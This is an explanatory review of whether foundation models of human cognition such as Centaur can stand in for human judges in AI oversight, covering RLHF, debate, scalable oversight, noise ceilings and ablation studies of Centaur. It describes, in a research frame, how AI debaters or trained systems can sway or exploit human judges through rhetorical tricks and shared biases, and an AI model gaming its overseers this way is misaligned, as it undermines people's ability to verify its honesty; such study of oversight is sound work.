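# Foundation models of human cognition as simulated human judges for AI oversight

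## What is a simulated human judge, and why would anyone want one?

A simulated human judge is a model whose output is used in place of a human evaluator's verdict. AI developers rely on people to compare a chatbot's answers, grade finished systems, and decide which of two AI systems made the better case in a debate. But people are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. A model that predicted their verdicts well could supply far more of them.

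One candidate from psychology is a foundation model of human cognition, a general model that learns from behaviour in many experiments and predicts what a person will choose in a task described in words. The best known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by further training an existing language model on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments. Such models predict behaviour without reproducing a brain. Binz and colleagues offered Centaur as an aid to theories of the mind, so using it to judge AI output needs its own evidence.

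### Where human judgments enter AI development

The most familiar use of human judgment in AI development is in training. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, describe how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works. Annotators say which of several responses they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to those preferences, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Human judgment is also used before and after this stage. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list curating training data, auditing systems, and overseeing systems as they carry out tasks. They count limited attention and throughput among the main bottlenecks in human supervision.

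Using experts to evaluate finished AI systems is expensive. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages, which probably understates the market price of people with that much experience. The researchers collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. At $86 each, those 1,980 comparisons would cost about $170,000 for a single model, although later reviews of the same task may well be faster. Two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

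Experiments on oversight methods usually recruit ordinary people, who cost much less. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes. The difficulty is getting enough participants. Their study tested whether four rhetorical tricks sway people who judge a debate, with 369 usable participants spread over 68 dialogues. That was enough to show an effect of the tricks taken together, but not of any one of them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with people and with language models as judges, and analysed 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models.

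### Scalable oversight and debate

Some AI output is too hard for an evaluator to check, whatever the budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. According to AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the basic idea is to reduce a hard problem to easier ones that people can judge reliably. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes between using scalable oversight as a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy and using it as a check that catches a false statement or a bad action while the model is in use. One simple method gives the human rater an AI assistant. In *Scalable Oversight*,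 a talk about work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described an assistant that researches factual claims and writes a report for the rater. The main hazard she described is that raters who trust the assistant too much follow it when it is wrong, and then do worse than they would have alone.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. AISI describes it as a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss, and the systems learn by playing against themselves. A debater has reason to tell the truth if it can expect its opponent to expose a lie convincingly. The judge has to follow a dispute about the work, which should be easier than assessing all of it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that even an expert would find it very difficult to judge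 the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly. Methods in which several models discuss a question and vote are also called "debate", but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats these as a separate family because they have no judge to persuade.

The method depends on the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, and one of its four key claims is that a system which does well at debate is mostly honest. That claim fails if judges reward something other than the truth. The evidence on human judges is mixed. Carro and colleagues had people answer questions about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.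 But Liu and colleagues found that the rhetorical tricks they tested, including needless jargon and extra length, moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right. Designers of oversight methods need to know both results, and both research teams had to recruit people to get them.

### Three kinds of automated judge

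Three kinds of model might replace those people, and they are used to answer different questions. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot what it means to test positive for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The chatbot replies, in clear and confident prose, that the patient is 95% likely to be ill. The right figure is about 2%, because among 1,000 people, one ill person and about fifty healthy ones test positive.

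An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer asks to grade outputs, without training it to reproduce human choices and errors. If the developer asks whether the reply is good, a competent LLM judge should answer no. LLM judges are already common substitutes for experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI systems per unit of energy, used them on GDPval tasks in place of the original graders. One such judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could be about 15 percentage points higher or lower.

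A reward model predicts the score that raters gave to similar answers. If those raters tended to approve clear, confident replies and seldom checked the arithmetic, the chatbot's wrong answer will score well. Liu and colleagues note that preference judgments can reflect length, persuasiveness or agreement with the annotator's own views. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add that irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences and that seeing an initial number skews their estimates. They argue that the same distortions affect the feedback used to train commercial systems. A reward model therefore learns its raters' mistakes, and developers then use its score as a measure of quality.

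A developer would use a model of human cognition to predict what a person would say on reading the reply, allowing for the possibility that the reply fools them. The model might output a 70% chance that the reader approves (an invented figure). If the developer added a rebuttal from a second AI system or gave the reader only ten seconds, the prediction should change as real readers' responses would. Like a reward model, this kind of model learns from human behaviour, but it is trained on many kinds of task and is partly meant to predict people's mistakes.

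Some systems do not fit neatly into one kind. OpenAI trained GDPval's automated grader to compare pieces of work as the experts do, which puts it somewhere between an LLM judge and a reward model. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for them.

### A correct judge and a faithful judge

The best possible LLM judge would reject the chatbot's reply, while the best possible model of human cognition would predict that many people accept it. Both outputs would be right, because the LLM judge is meant to be correct, which means giving the true verdict, and the model of human cognition is meant to be faithful, which means giving the verdict people would give, even when they are wrong.

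The kind of judge a developer needs depends on the use. For scoring a benchmark or rewarding a system in training, the aim is usually the truth, so human error only gets in the way. For testing an oversight method, the aim is to learn whether real people would reach the truth with its help, and a judge that no argument can mislead is useless for this. If Liu and colleagues had replaced their participants with a judge immune to jargon and padding, they would have measured no shift, and debate would have looked safer than it is. The opposite mistake would be to train the chatbot to satisfy a faithful judge, which would reward the 95% answer for as long as people believed it.

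A faithful simulated judge makes mistakes on the same questions as people do, which is harder to achieve than matching their error rate. AISI's agenda focuses mainly on systematic error, which comes from shared biases, limited attention and flaws in reasoning. Pooling many raters largely cancels out random errors but not shared ones, which a system in training can learn to exploit. A model that was wrong as often as people, but on different questions, would not help developers find these weaknesses.

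General language models do not seem to meet this standard without further training. Carro and colleagues chose their human judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, and they wrote matching beliefs into their model judges' instructions. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy by 16 points. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy barely changed (52.3% before, 50.8% after), and it fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among the copies given a false belief. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly under the same conditions. A researcher who had used only models would have reached a different conclusion about debate depending on which model was the judge.

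More capable models will not necessarily fix this. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that human judges outperformed language models in every protocol it tested, so a better model at that time would also have matched people more closely, but that may no longer be true. When Carro and colleagues assigned no beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of the questions correctly before any debate began. A judge that already knows the answer cannot show how a person who does not know it would respond to the arguments.

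Researchers still use simulated judges of this sort. While preparing their dialogues, Liu and colleagues had six language models act as participants. They kept a manipulated dialogue only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way. This is a sensible way to reduce recruitment, but it selects for tricks that work on language models and would discard any that fool only people before a person saw them.

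### How to measure faithfulness

A count of correct guesses is too coarse to measure faithfulness, because people who face the same question often answer differently. Binz and colleagues scored Centaur by negative log-likelihood, averaged over responses. For a single choice, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better. With two options, a coin-flip guess gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores 0.69. A model scores 0.11 if it gave the chosen option a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave that option 0.1.

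The measure penalizes overconfidence. Suppose 80% of readers approve the chatbot's reply. A model that puts the chance of approval at 80% will score 0.50 on average. One that puts it at 99% will score 0.93, which is worse than the coin flip, even though it predicts the majority verdict every time. Scores also depend on the number of options. Blind guessing among four options scores 1.39, so it makes little sense to compare raw scores from tasks with different numbers of options.

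In the same example, no model could average better than 0.50 without information that distinguished the readers who approved from the rest. This limit is the noise ceiling, the best prediction possible given that people's answers are partly random. (With negative log-likelihood, the "ceiling" is the lowest achievable score.) *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) defines it as an estimate of how well the true, data-generating model would perform. Researchers usually estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), for instance, compares each participant's answers with the average of everyone who saw the same faces. This gives the upper bound when the average includes the participant's own answers and the lower bound when it leaves them out. The procedure requires several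 people to respond to the same item. In tasks where each choice depends on the results of earlier ones, hardly any two people face the same situation, so the ceiling is much harder to estimate.

Agreement between human raters is often used to estimate how accurately a model could predict a human's verdict, but this estimate can be too low. Randomness in both experts' judgments contributes to their disagreement, while a model that always predicted the majority verdict would add no randomness of its own. In GDPval, pairs of experts agree 71% of the time. If there are two possible verdicts and the experts judge independently, such a model would match a single expert between 71% and 82% of the time. GDPval's automated grader matches experts 66% of the time, so under these assumptions it falls 5 to 16 percentage points short of the best possible prediction.

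## How was Centaur built, and how well does it predict people's choices?

Centaur grew out of a smaller 2023 project, described in *Turning Large Language Models into Cognitive Models* (Binz and Schulz, 2024). Binz and Schulz gave descriptions of gambling tasks to LLaMA, an open language model from Meta with 65 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and recorded the activity in its final layer. Without changing LLaMA itself, they used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to convert that activity into a probability for each choice. They called the combination CENTaUR and fitted it to two tasks. On both, it predicted people's choices better than the specialized psychological models did, while LLaMA alone did little better than a coin flip. They also tested CENTaUR on a third task, not used in the fitting, in which people chose between a gamble with stated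 odds and one they knew only from a list of past outcomes. Its average error per choice (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) was 0.52, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip and 0.73 for LLaMA alone.

Centaur extends the idea to 160 experiments, and its training reaches into every layer of the language model.

### From experiments to text

Binz and colleagues first assembled the training data, Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, an average of about 178 each. They chose experiments that had public trial-by-trial data and could be put into words without losing much information, and they aimed for a broad range of topics. They sorted the tasks into six families.

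| Task family | Example |
|---|---|
| Multi-armed bandits | Choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts |
| Decision-making | Choosing between two lotteries with stated odds |
| Memory | Saying whether a letter matches the one shown two steps earlier |
| Supervised learning | Learning from feedback which tarot cards go with rain |
| Markov decision processes | Choosing a spaceship, then trading with an alien on the planet where it lands |
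| Miscellaneous | Picking the odd one out of three objects |

The 160 experiments are less varied than a reader might expect. *Centaur*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), describes each dataset, and 79 of the experiments come from a single collection. In all 79, people sampled from two unknown lotteries before choosing one for real. The preprint lists scores for 40 kinds of task, and none of them has people compare two chatbot answers or pick the winner of a debate.

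The researchers converted the experiments to text by hand. Each document covers one participant's complete session and runs to at most about 32,768 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes). It starts with instructions that closely follow the original study, then presents the trials in order. In one example, lottery N offers 4 points with 80% probability and otherwise nothing, while lottery U offers 3 points for certain. The next line reads "You press U", and a new pair of lotteries follows. This participant chose U even though N is worth 3.2 points on average, the sort of departure from the best choice that the model has to learn.

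In the training text, double angle brackets enclose every human response, such as the letter U. The model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, recommends the same format for users' own prompts. To get a prediction, a user supplies the session so far, ending just after the opening brackets, and reads the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. A developer who wanted a verdict on a chatbot's reply would have to use this format, with instructions to the rater, the reply, and keys to press for "approve" or "reject". The format also excludes experiments that depend on pictures or sounds that words cannot convey, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias.

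### Training on human responses only

Centaur's base model was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Training a language model adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how poorly it predicts the tokens of a text. The loss ordinarily counts every token, but Centaur's counted only the tokens of human responses.

Psych-101 contains about 254 million tokens, or 24 for every choice. Most belong to instructions and to outcomes such as the payout of a slot machine. The loss counts only the tokens of people's responses, because counting all of them would have trained the model mainly to reproduce instructions and guess payouts, and neither task provides information about people. The model still takes the other text as input, since it needs the instructions and previous payouts to predict the next choice. The loss is the same negative log-likelihood that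 the researchers later used to compare Centaur with rival models, so training directly optimized the measure used in that comparison.

Adjusting all 70 billion parameters would have taken far more computing power than the researchers used. They froze the parameters and added low-rank adapters, small sets of new numbers attached to the existing layers. A layer normally multiplies its input, X, by a large grid of numbers, W. With an adapter, the output Y becomes

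Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ condenses the input to eight numbers (the adapter's rank), L₂ expands them to the size of the output, and α sets how much the addition counts. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs (an illustrative size), W contains 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain 128,000, or 0.2% as many. Across the whole model, the adapters added roughly 105 million parameters, an increase of 0.15%.

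To save memory, the researchers also stored each frozen parameter in four bits, which allows only 16 different values. The 70 billion parameters then take up about 35 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single A100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training took about five days and went through the data once. When the researchers trained the model for longer, it began to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training data that did not help with new data.

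Because the adapters are so small, Centaur gets nearly all its general knowledge from Llama. Binz and colleagues checked whether the adapters had damaged that knowledge and found no significant drop on five standard tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge. Centaur did better than Llama on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, so training on people's choices did not make it more likely to repeat them. Developers who want to use Centaur to predict which false claims people will believe therefore have reason to test it on that task first.

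The researchers also checked whether any additional training would have helped. They tested three other versions of Llama, which their developers had trained to follow instructions, to reason, or to play roles and act as agents. None predicted people's choices better than the plain base model. Developers usually choose LLM judges that follow instructions well, but on this evidence, that ability does not make a model better at predicting what people will choose.

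### Predicting new participants in familiar experiments

For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%, who had done the same tasks. They compared Centaur with Llama and with 14 domain-specific cognitive models, which are hand-built mathematical models of behaviour in one kind of task. The model for lotteries, for example, comes from prospect theory, an influential account of how people distort odds and weigh losses against gains.

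Over 992,867 responses, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the domain-specific models. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to minus each score gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the options people chose. This mean was 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the domain-specific models. A few confident mistakes lower a geometric mean sharply.

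The 64% differs from the share of choices that Centaur predicts correctly, which depends on how its confidence varies from one choice to the next. Suppose that every task had two options and that Centaur's probabilities were accurate, so that options it rates at 80% are chosen 80% of the time. A score of 0.44 would then mean that the option it rated more likely was chosen 84% of the time if it were equally confident about every choice, or 68% if it were certain about some choices and gave each option 50% on the rest. Under the same assumptions, the domain-specific models would be right between 60% and 75% of the time.

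So even in experiments it was trained on, Centaur could be wrong about between one in six and one in three verdicts. That error rate is too high for a developer who needs to predict a particular rater's verdict. It may be acceptable for estimating what share of raters would approve an answer, as long as the errors don't all go in the same direction, as they would if Centaur consistently overestimated how many people notice a false claim.

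Scores also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives scores from the preprint by Binz and colleagues for six experiments, along with the score for blind guessing.

| Experiment | Guessing | Centaur | Llama | Domain-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two products rated by four experts | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Choosing between two gambles (the choices13k dataset) | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
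| Choosing a spaceship, then an alien | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Choosing between two lotteries with stated odds | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Predicting the weather from tarot cards | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Picking the odd one out of three objects | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.14 | 0.83 |

Centaur's typical probability for the option people chose was 94% for products but only 58% for weather forecasts. Llama did worse than random guessing in two of the six, a sign of overconfidence. Some of Centaur's improvement from training may therefore come from better estimates of how much people's choices vary, as well as better predictions of which option they prefer. A simulated judge needs both, because a developer will want to know whether 60% or 95% of people would accept a misleading answer.

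Centaur beat Llama in every experiment. By the researchers' count, it also beat the domain-specific models in all but one, a task about judging grammar. The preprint's text also gives one exception, but its table shows a second, a slot-machine task. With nearly a million responses, even a tiny advantage would be statistically significant, so the size of the advantage is more informative. It was about 0.2 standard deviations over both Llama and the domain-specific models, which psychologists conventionally call small.

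Llama might already have been trained on the experiments' data from the internet, so the researchers looked for signs of memorized text in the opening part of each experiment, up to the first human choice. They found none. This check only tests for memorized wording, so it would not reveal whether Llama had been trained on published articles that describe how people usually behave in these experiments, which is quite likely for classic ones. Llama's own poor scores suggest that any such training did not help it much.

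### How much comes from knowing the person

The comparison with the domain-specific models gives Centaur an advantage, because the researchers fitted each of those models with one set of parameters for all participants. The lottery model therefore makes the same prediction for a cautious person as for a bold one. Centaur's input includes everything the participant has done so far in the session, so its predictions can adapt to the person without refitting.

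In the earlier project, Binz and Schulz compared CENTaUR with a hand-built model on the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines and know how many choices they have left. With one set of parameters for all 60 participants, CENTaUR scored 0.386 per choice and the hand-built model 0.432 (lower is better). When both models could adjust to each participant, the scores improved to 0.356 and 0.360, and the gap between them shrank by more than 90%.

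A case study in the *Nature* paper suggests the same thing. Binz and colleagues looked for a simple model that could match Centaur on the experiment with the two products, this time fitting its parameters to each participant separately. They used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of the participants' strategies. In that description, people count favourable ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break a tie. A formula based on this strategy scored 181.7 on a measure that combines fit with a penalty for complexity (lower is better), while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then inspected choices that Centaur had predicted well and the formula had not, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised formula that blends the two rules scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

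For this task, a developer could replace a 70-billion-parameter model with a short formula that anyone can inspect. The researchers used Centaur to find the choices their formula failed to predict. They could do this with data from fewer than 100 participants, although their method normally needs a large dataset for each experiment.

### The noise-ceiling analysis

The best way to judge a score of 0.44 would be to compare it with the noise ceiling. But in most of Psych-101, each choice depends on earlier ones, so Binz and colleagues estimated the ceiling for only two experiments, choices13k and one in which people chose between rewards that arrive at different times.

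In both, Centaur did substantially better than the estimated ceiling. This is possible because the ceiling is an estimate of the best a predictor could do from the question alone, without distinguishing between participants, and Centaur also had each participant's earlier answers. Someone who has turned down the last ten risky gambles will probably turn down the next one, and a model given those ten answers can predict this better than one given only the odds.

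The researchers then removed this advantage by giving Centaur each question on its own. Its performance fell to about half of the estimated ceiling, roughly level with the domain-specific models. In these two experiments, then, Centaur's lead came from the record of the person's previous answers. (Whether it sometimes relies on that record instead of the task in front of it has become a matter of dispute.)

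The second result is more relevant to a developer who wants to predict the verdict of a rater they know nothing about. Centaur may then do no better than a good model built for the task, if one exists. A developer who has a rater's past verdicts should include them in the prompt. This would suit a company that employs the same annotators for months better than a study that recruits each participant for 15 minutes.

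### Three tests on unfamiliar tasks

Psych-101 contains no experiments in which people judge AI output, so a simulated judge would have to work on tasks outside its training data. Binz and colleagues ran three main tests of Centaur on such tasks, each intended to be further from the training data than the last. When they compared Centaur with a domain-specific model, they took that model's parameters from the most similar experiment in Psych-101.

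The first test changed the story of the two-step task but kept its structure. In the Psych-101 version, people choose a spaceship that usually flies to a particular planet, then choose an alien there who may have treasure. In the new version, a musician flies by magic carpet to one of two mountains and plays the flute for genies. Over 9,702 responses from 24 people, Centaur scored 0.51, Llama 0.63 and the domain-specific model 0.61. Centaur's typical probability for the actual choice was 60%, almost the same as for the spaceship version, so the new story had little effect on how well it predicted choices.

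The second test added a third option. In the game Maggie's farm, people pick apples from one of three trees and try to get the largest. Psych-101 has bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur scored 0.42 over 510,154 responses, which means it typically gave a probability of 66% to the choice a person made. Llama scored 0.62 and the domain-specific model scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 expected from random guessing.

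The domain-specific model probably scored poorly because its parameters came from the horizon task, where rewards run to dozens of points, while the apples in the preprint's example measure between 1 and 10 centimetres. The model multiplies an option's estimated value by a fixed number to predict how strongly people will prefer it. If that number suits differences of 20 points, a difference of 3 centimetres will have almost no effect on the prediction. Centaur coped with the change of units without any adjustment, which is an advantage in a general model. But the size of its lead is weak evidence that the theory behind the domain-specific model is wrong.

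The third test used logical reasoning, a kind of problem the researchers had deliberately kept out of Psych-101. They tested Centaur on a study with questions based on the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama scored 1.92. The researchers had no domain-specific model to compare, because nothing in the training data was similar enough to supply its parameters.

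The average of 1.65 covers more than the logic questions, so it isn't necessarily worse than chance, even though guessing blindly among the five answer options in the preprint's example scores 1.61. The study collected 99,204 responses from 3,543 people, which is exactly 28 each, and only 20 of the 28 can be answers to the 20 logic questions. The example session begins with four other responses, in which the participant estimates how many questions they will get right, how they will rank against other people, and how hard such problems are for others and for themselves. These estimates are numbers on scales with up to about 100 steps, and a model will usually give a low probability to the exact number someone picks. The paper's chart includes a line for random guessing but does not print its value, which would not be 1.61 for this mixture of responses.

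A rough calculation suggests that Centaur beat chance on the logic questions. Its score on them would be worse than 1.61, the score for guessing, only if it averaged less than 1.75 on the other eight responses. In another experiment, where people estimated probabilities as percentages, Centaur averaged 2.37 per response. If the eight responses were about as hard to predict as those, its score on the logic questions was about 1.36, which corresponds to a typical probability of 26% for the chosen answer, compared with 20% for guessing. This estimate depends on that assumption, and confirming it would require separate scores for the two kinds of response.

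An edge that small would be of little use for predicting one person's answer to one question. Logical reasoning is also closer to a debate judge's task than picking apples is, since the participant has to read a short argument and decide what follows from it. In the two tests that Centaur passed comfortably, it had to predict familiar behaviour in a slightly different setting, so they are weaker evidence of how well it would predict someone reading an argument for the first time.

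The researchers also ran six smaller tests on other unfamiliar tasks, including moral dilemmas, economic games and questions about everyday behaviour. Centaur predicted people's responses significantly better than Llama in five of them. In the sixth, where people made a long sequence of connected decisions, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14).

The size of the base model also seems to matter. Binz and colleagues trained a smaller version, Minitaur, in the same way from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It runs on hardware that anyone can use for free, and it predicts people's choices well in experiments close to its training data. It is less reliable than Centaur on unfamiliar experiments, so it is a poor choice for judging AI output, where every task would be unfamiliar.

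## Does the model use the task in front of it or only the pattern of past answers?

Centaur receives a person's earlier answers along with the task, and those answers alone can be enough for a respectable score. This matters for a simulated judge because a verdict on a chatbot's reply is useless unless it depends on the reply.

If a rater approves 80% of the answers she sees, a model that ignores the answers and always predicts an 80% chance of approval will score 0.50 on average, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip (lower is better). If 80% of the answers are correct, and the rater approves 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones, her overall approval rate is still 80%. A model that could tell correct answers from incorrect ones and knew these rates would score 0.26. The fixed prediction achieves 44% of the improvement from 0.69 to 0.26 without using the answers, but it predicts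 an 80% chance of approval for incorrect answers when the true figure is 20%.

### Two attempts to remove the task

Xie and Zhu (2025) argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage over domain-specific models comes from patterns in people's sequences of choices. Under this shortcut hypothesis, the model predicts the next answer mainly from the earlier ones and makes little use of the task.

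Xie and Zhu tested whether Centaur uses the task or only the pattern of past answers. They first deleted the task and kept the choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reconstructs the altered prompts. In one experiment, participants see the values of several cues and respond with one of nine numbers. Xie and Zhu deleted the cues, which left little more than a list of numbers, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than domain-specific models did. In other experiments, they kept the task and deleted the earlier choices. Centaur then had to predict every choice in isolation, and it underperformed.

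Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, saw a possible gap in the first test. Centaur might have worked out what the task was from the text that remained. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and altered the prompts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions and kept the description of each trial. Centaur beat the domain-specific models on all four tasks and beat Llama on two.
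- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. The outcome was the same: ahead of the domain-specific models on all four tasks and of Llama on two.
- They removed everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the domain-specific models on two of the four tasks.

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But on every task, Centaur predicted people's choices significantly better with the original prompt than with any of the altered prompts, so the text they removed had helped. Liu and Ding acknowledged this and suggested that the original prompts may have worked better partly because they resembled Centaur's training data.

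The instruction to output J is a poor test of a model meant to predict people. After this false instruction, the prompt still described a participant who pressed other keys too. A good predictor should infer that the participant is not following the instruction, and a model that followed it would have predicted the participant badly. A fairer test would give real people different instructions for the same task and check whether the model's predictions change as their choices do.

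Both studies also compared Centaur with domain-specific models, some of which are weak. Liu and Ding's four tasks are the ones on which Centaur had its largest leads over these models, according to the scores that Binz and colleagues published. A large lead can mean that Centaur did well or that the domain-specific model did badly. In one of the four tasks, people learn which kinds of tree to plant in each of two gardens, based on how leafy and branchy the trees are. The domain-specific model scores 0.91 on this task, which is worse than the 0.69 for blind guessing. On another, a learning task with three options, it scores 1.04, only slightly better than the 1.10 for guessing. A model can beat such weak models with almost no information, so comparing Centaur's score on an altered prompt with the score for guessing is more useful.

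### Separating the sources of information

Oh and Gobet made that comparison on a much larger scale. They divided the prompt into four kinds of information: the instructions (I), the stimuli shown on each trial (S), the feedback after each choice (F), and the participant's past choices (C). At each point, the model estimates the probability of the next choice given everything before it:

P(Cₜ₊₁ | I, S₁…Sₜ₊₁, F₁…Fₜ, C₁…Cₜ)

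The strongest form of the shortcut hypothesis implies that the model could predict just as well from C alone, without I, S and F. In a weaker form, the model may also use the layout of the prompt, which is the recurring arrangement of sentences around each choice, but not the meaning of those sentences.

To test both forms, they compared the full prompt with three reduced versions. The first removed the instructions. The second also replaced the specific content of every trial with a placeholder, so a tree with level 4 leafiness in the North garden became "a tree" and a payment of 50 points became "some points". The third kept only the participant's choices and a line naming the available keys.

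Oh and Gobet applied this to 32 experiments. They excluded memory experiments because a prompt that hides the word a person must remember no longer contains the task. Five of the 32 have no clear score for guessing because their response formats are mixed or continuous, so the main statistics cover the other 27. Oh and Gobet had already trained fourteen models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101 in the same general way as Centaur, and they used eight of them here.

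They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives each change:

R = (ln *k* − altered score) / (ln *k* − original score)

Here *k* is the number of options, so ln *k* is the score for blind guessing. R is 1 if the change leaves the model's score unchanged and 0 if the score becomes the same as for blind guessing. If a model predicted the rater in the first example perfectly, then lost access to the answers but still had her approval rate, its R would be 0.44.

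Averaged over the 27 experiments and eight models, R was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with the content masked, and −0.26 with only the choices left. Each drop was statistically significant, and all eight models showed the same order. Oh and Gobet attribute 12.5% of the total loss to the instructions, 75.7% to the content of stimuli and feedback, and 11.7% to the layout. The 75.7% is a share of the total loss, although their abstract describes it as the share of "learned information" that masking destroys. Masking alone lowered R by 0.96, nearly all of the original advantage. They conclude that both forms of the shortcut hypothesis fail.

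### The same test on Centaur

The eight models are smaller relatives of Centaur, but Oh and Gobet's appendix also reports the test on Centaur itself. The table shows its scores (lower is better) for seven of the experiments. Some differ slightly from the published scores, probably because Oh and Gobet used newer software.

| Experiment | Guessing | Full prompt | No instructions | Content masked | Choices only |
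|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two products rated by four experts | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Accepting or rejecting trees for a garden | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Predicting the weather from tarot cards | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Choosing between two gambles (choices13k) | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Turning over cards until a loss or a decision to stop | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
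| Finding a route through a subway network | 1.61 | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| Choosing a spaceship | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 |

Centaur's average R with the content masked, calculated from the full set of scores, is about −0.2, close to the figure for the smaller models, but this average is misleading because five of the 27 experiments have values below −1. Three of the five are versions of the spaceship task. In the version shown above, each trial offers one of two pairs of spaceships, and the masked prompt no longer names the pair. The model must therefore choose among four keys. Guessing among four keys gives a score of 1.39, but the R formula still uses 0.69, the score for guessing between two. Centaur's score of 1.18 is worse than that baseline mainly because the mask hid which options were available.

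The median is a better guide than the average. By that measure, Centaur keeps about 48% of its advantage over guessing when the content is masked and it has no information about what the person saw or won. It keeps about 25% when only the choices are left. Xie and Zhu were right that past choices and their layout account for a good deal of its performance, more than Oh and Gobet's average suggests.

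Centaur may still use the content when it is available, even with a value of one half. The ideal model of the rater uses the answers fully when it has them, yet it keeps 44% of its advantage without them. Past choices can also carry information about the content. Someone who keeps pressing the same slot machine has probably been winning on it, so a model that predicts another press is using the payouts indirectly.

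How much of its advantage Centaur keeps when the task content is masked depends on the kind of task. Past choices predict the next one well when the same options recur or one response is much more common than the other. In the card-turning task, Centaur keeps about 86% of its advantage. It loses all of it when each trial presents something new to evaluate, as with the products, the trees and the tarot cards. Judging AI output resembles this second group, since a rater seldom sees the same answer twice. The product task, which shows two products with expert ratings, is probably the closest of these to comparing two chatbot replies. Centaur's score on it falls from 0.06 to worse than guessing without the ratings, so the model was using them.

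This evidence favours using Centaur as a judge, with one reservation. Psychologists usually vary the items in such experiments so that earlier answers reveal little about the next one, and a model cannot do well by relying on past answers alone. But if a rater approves 80% of what she sees, a model can be right 80% of the time by always predicting approval. The ablations do not show how much Centaur would rely on her approval rate when judging one of the few answers she would reject.

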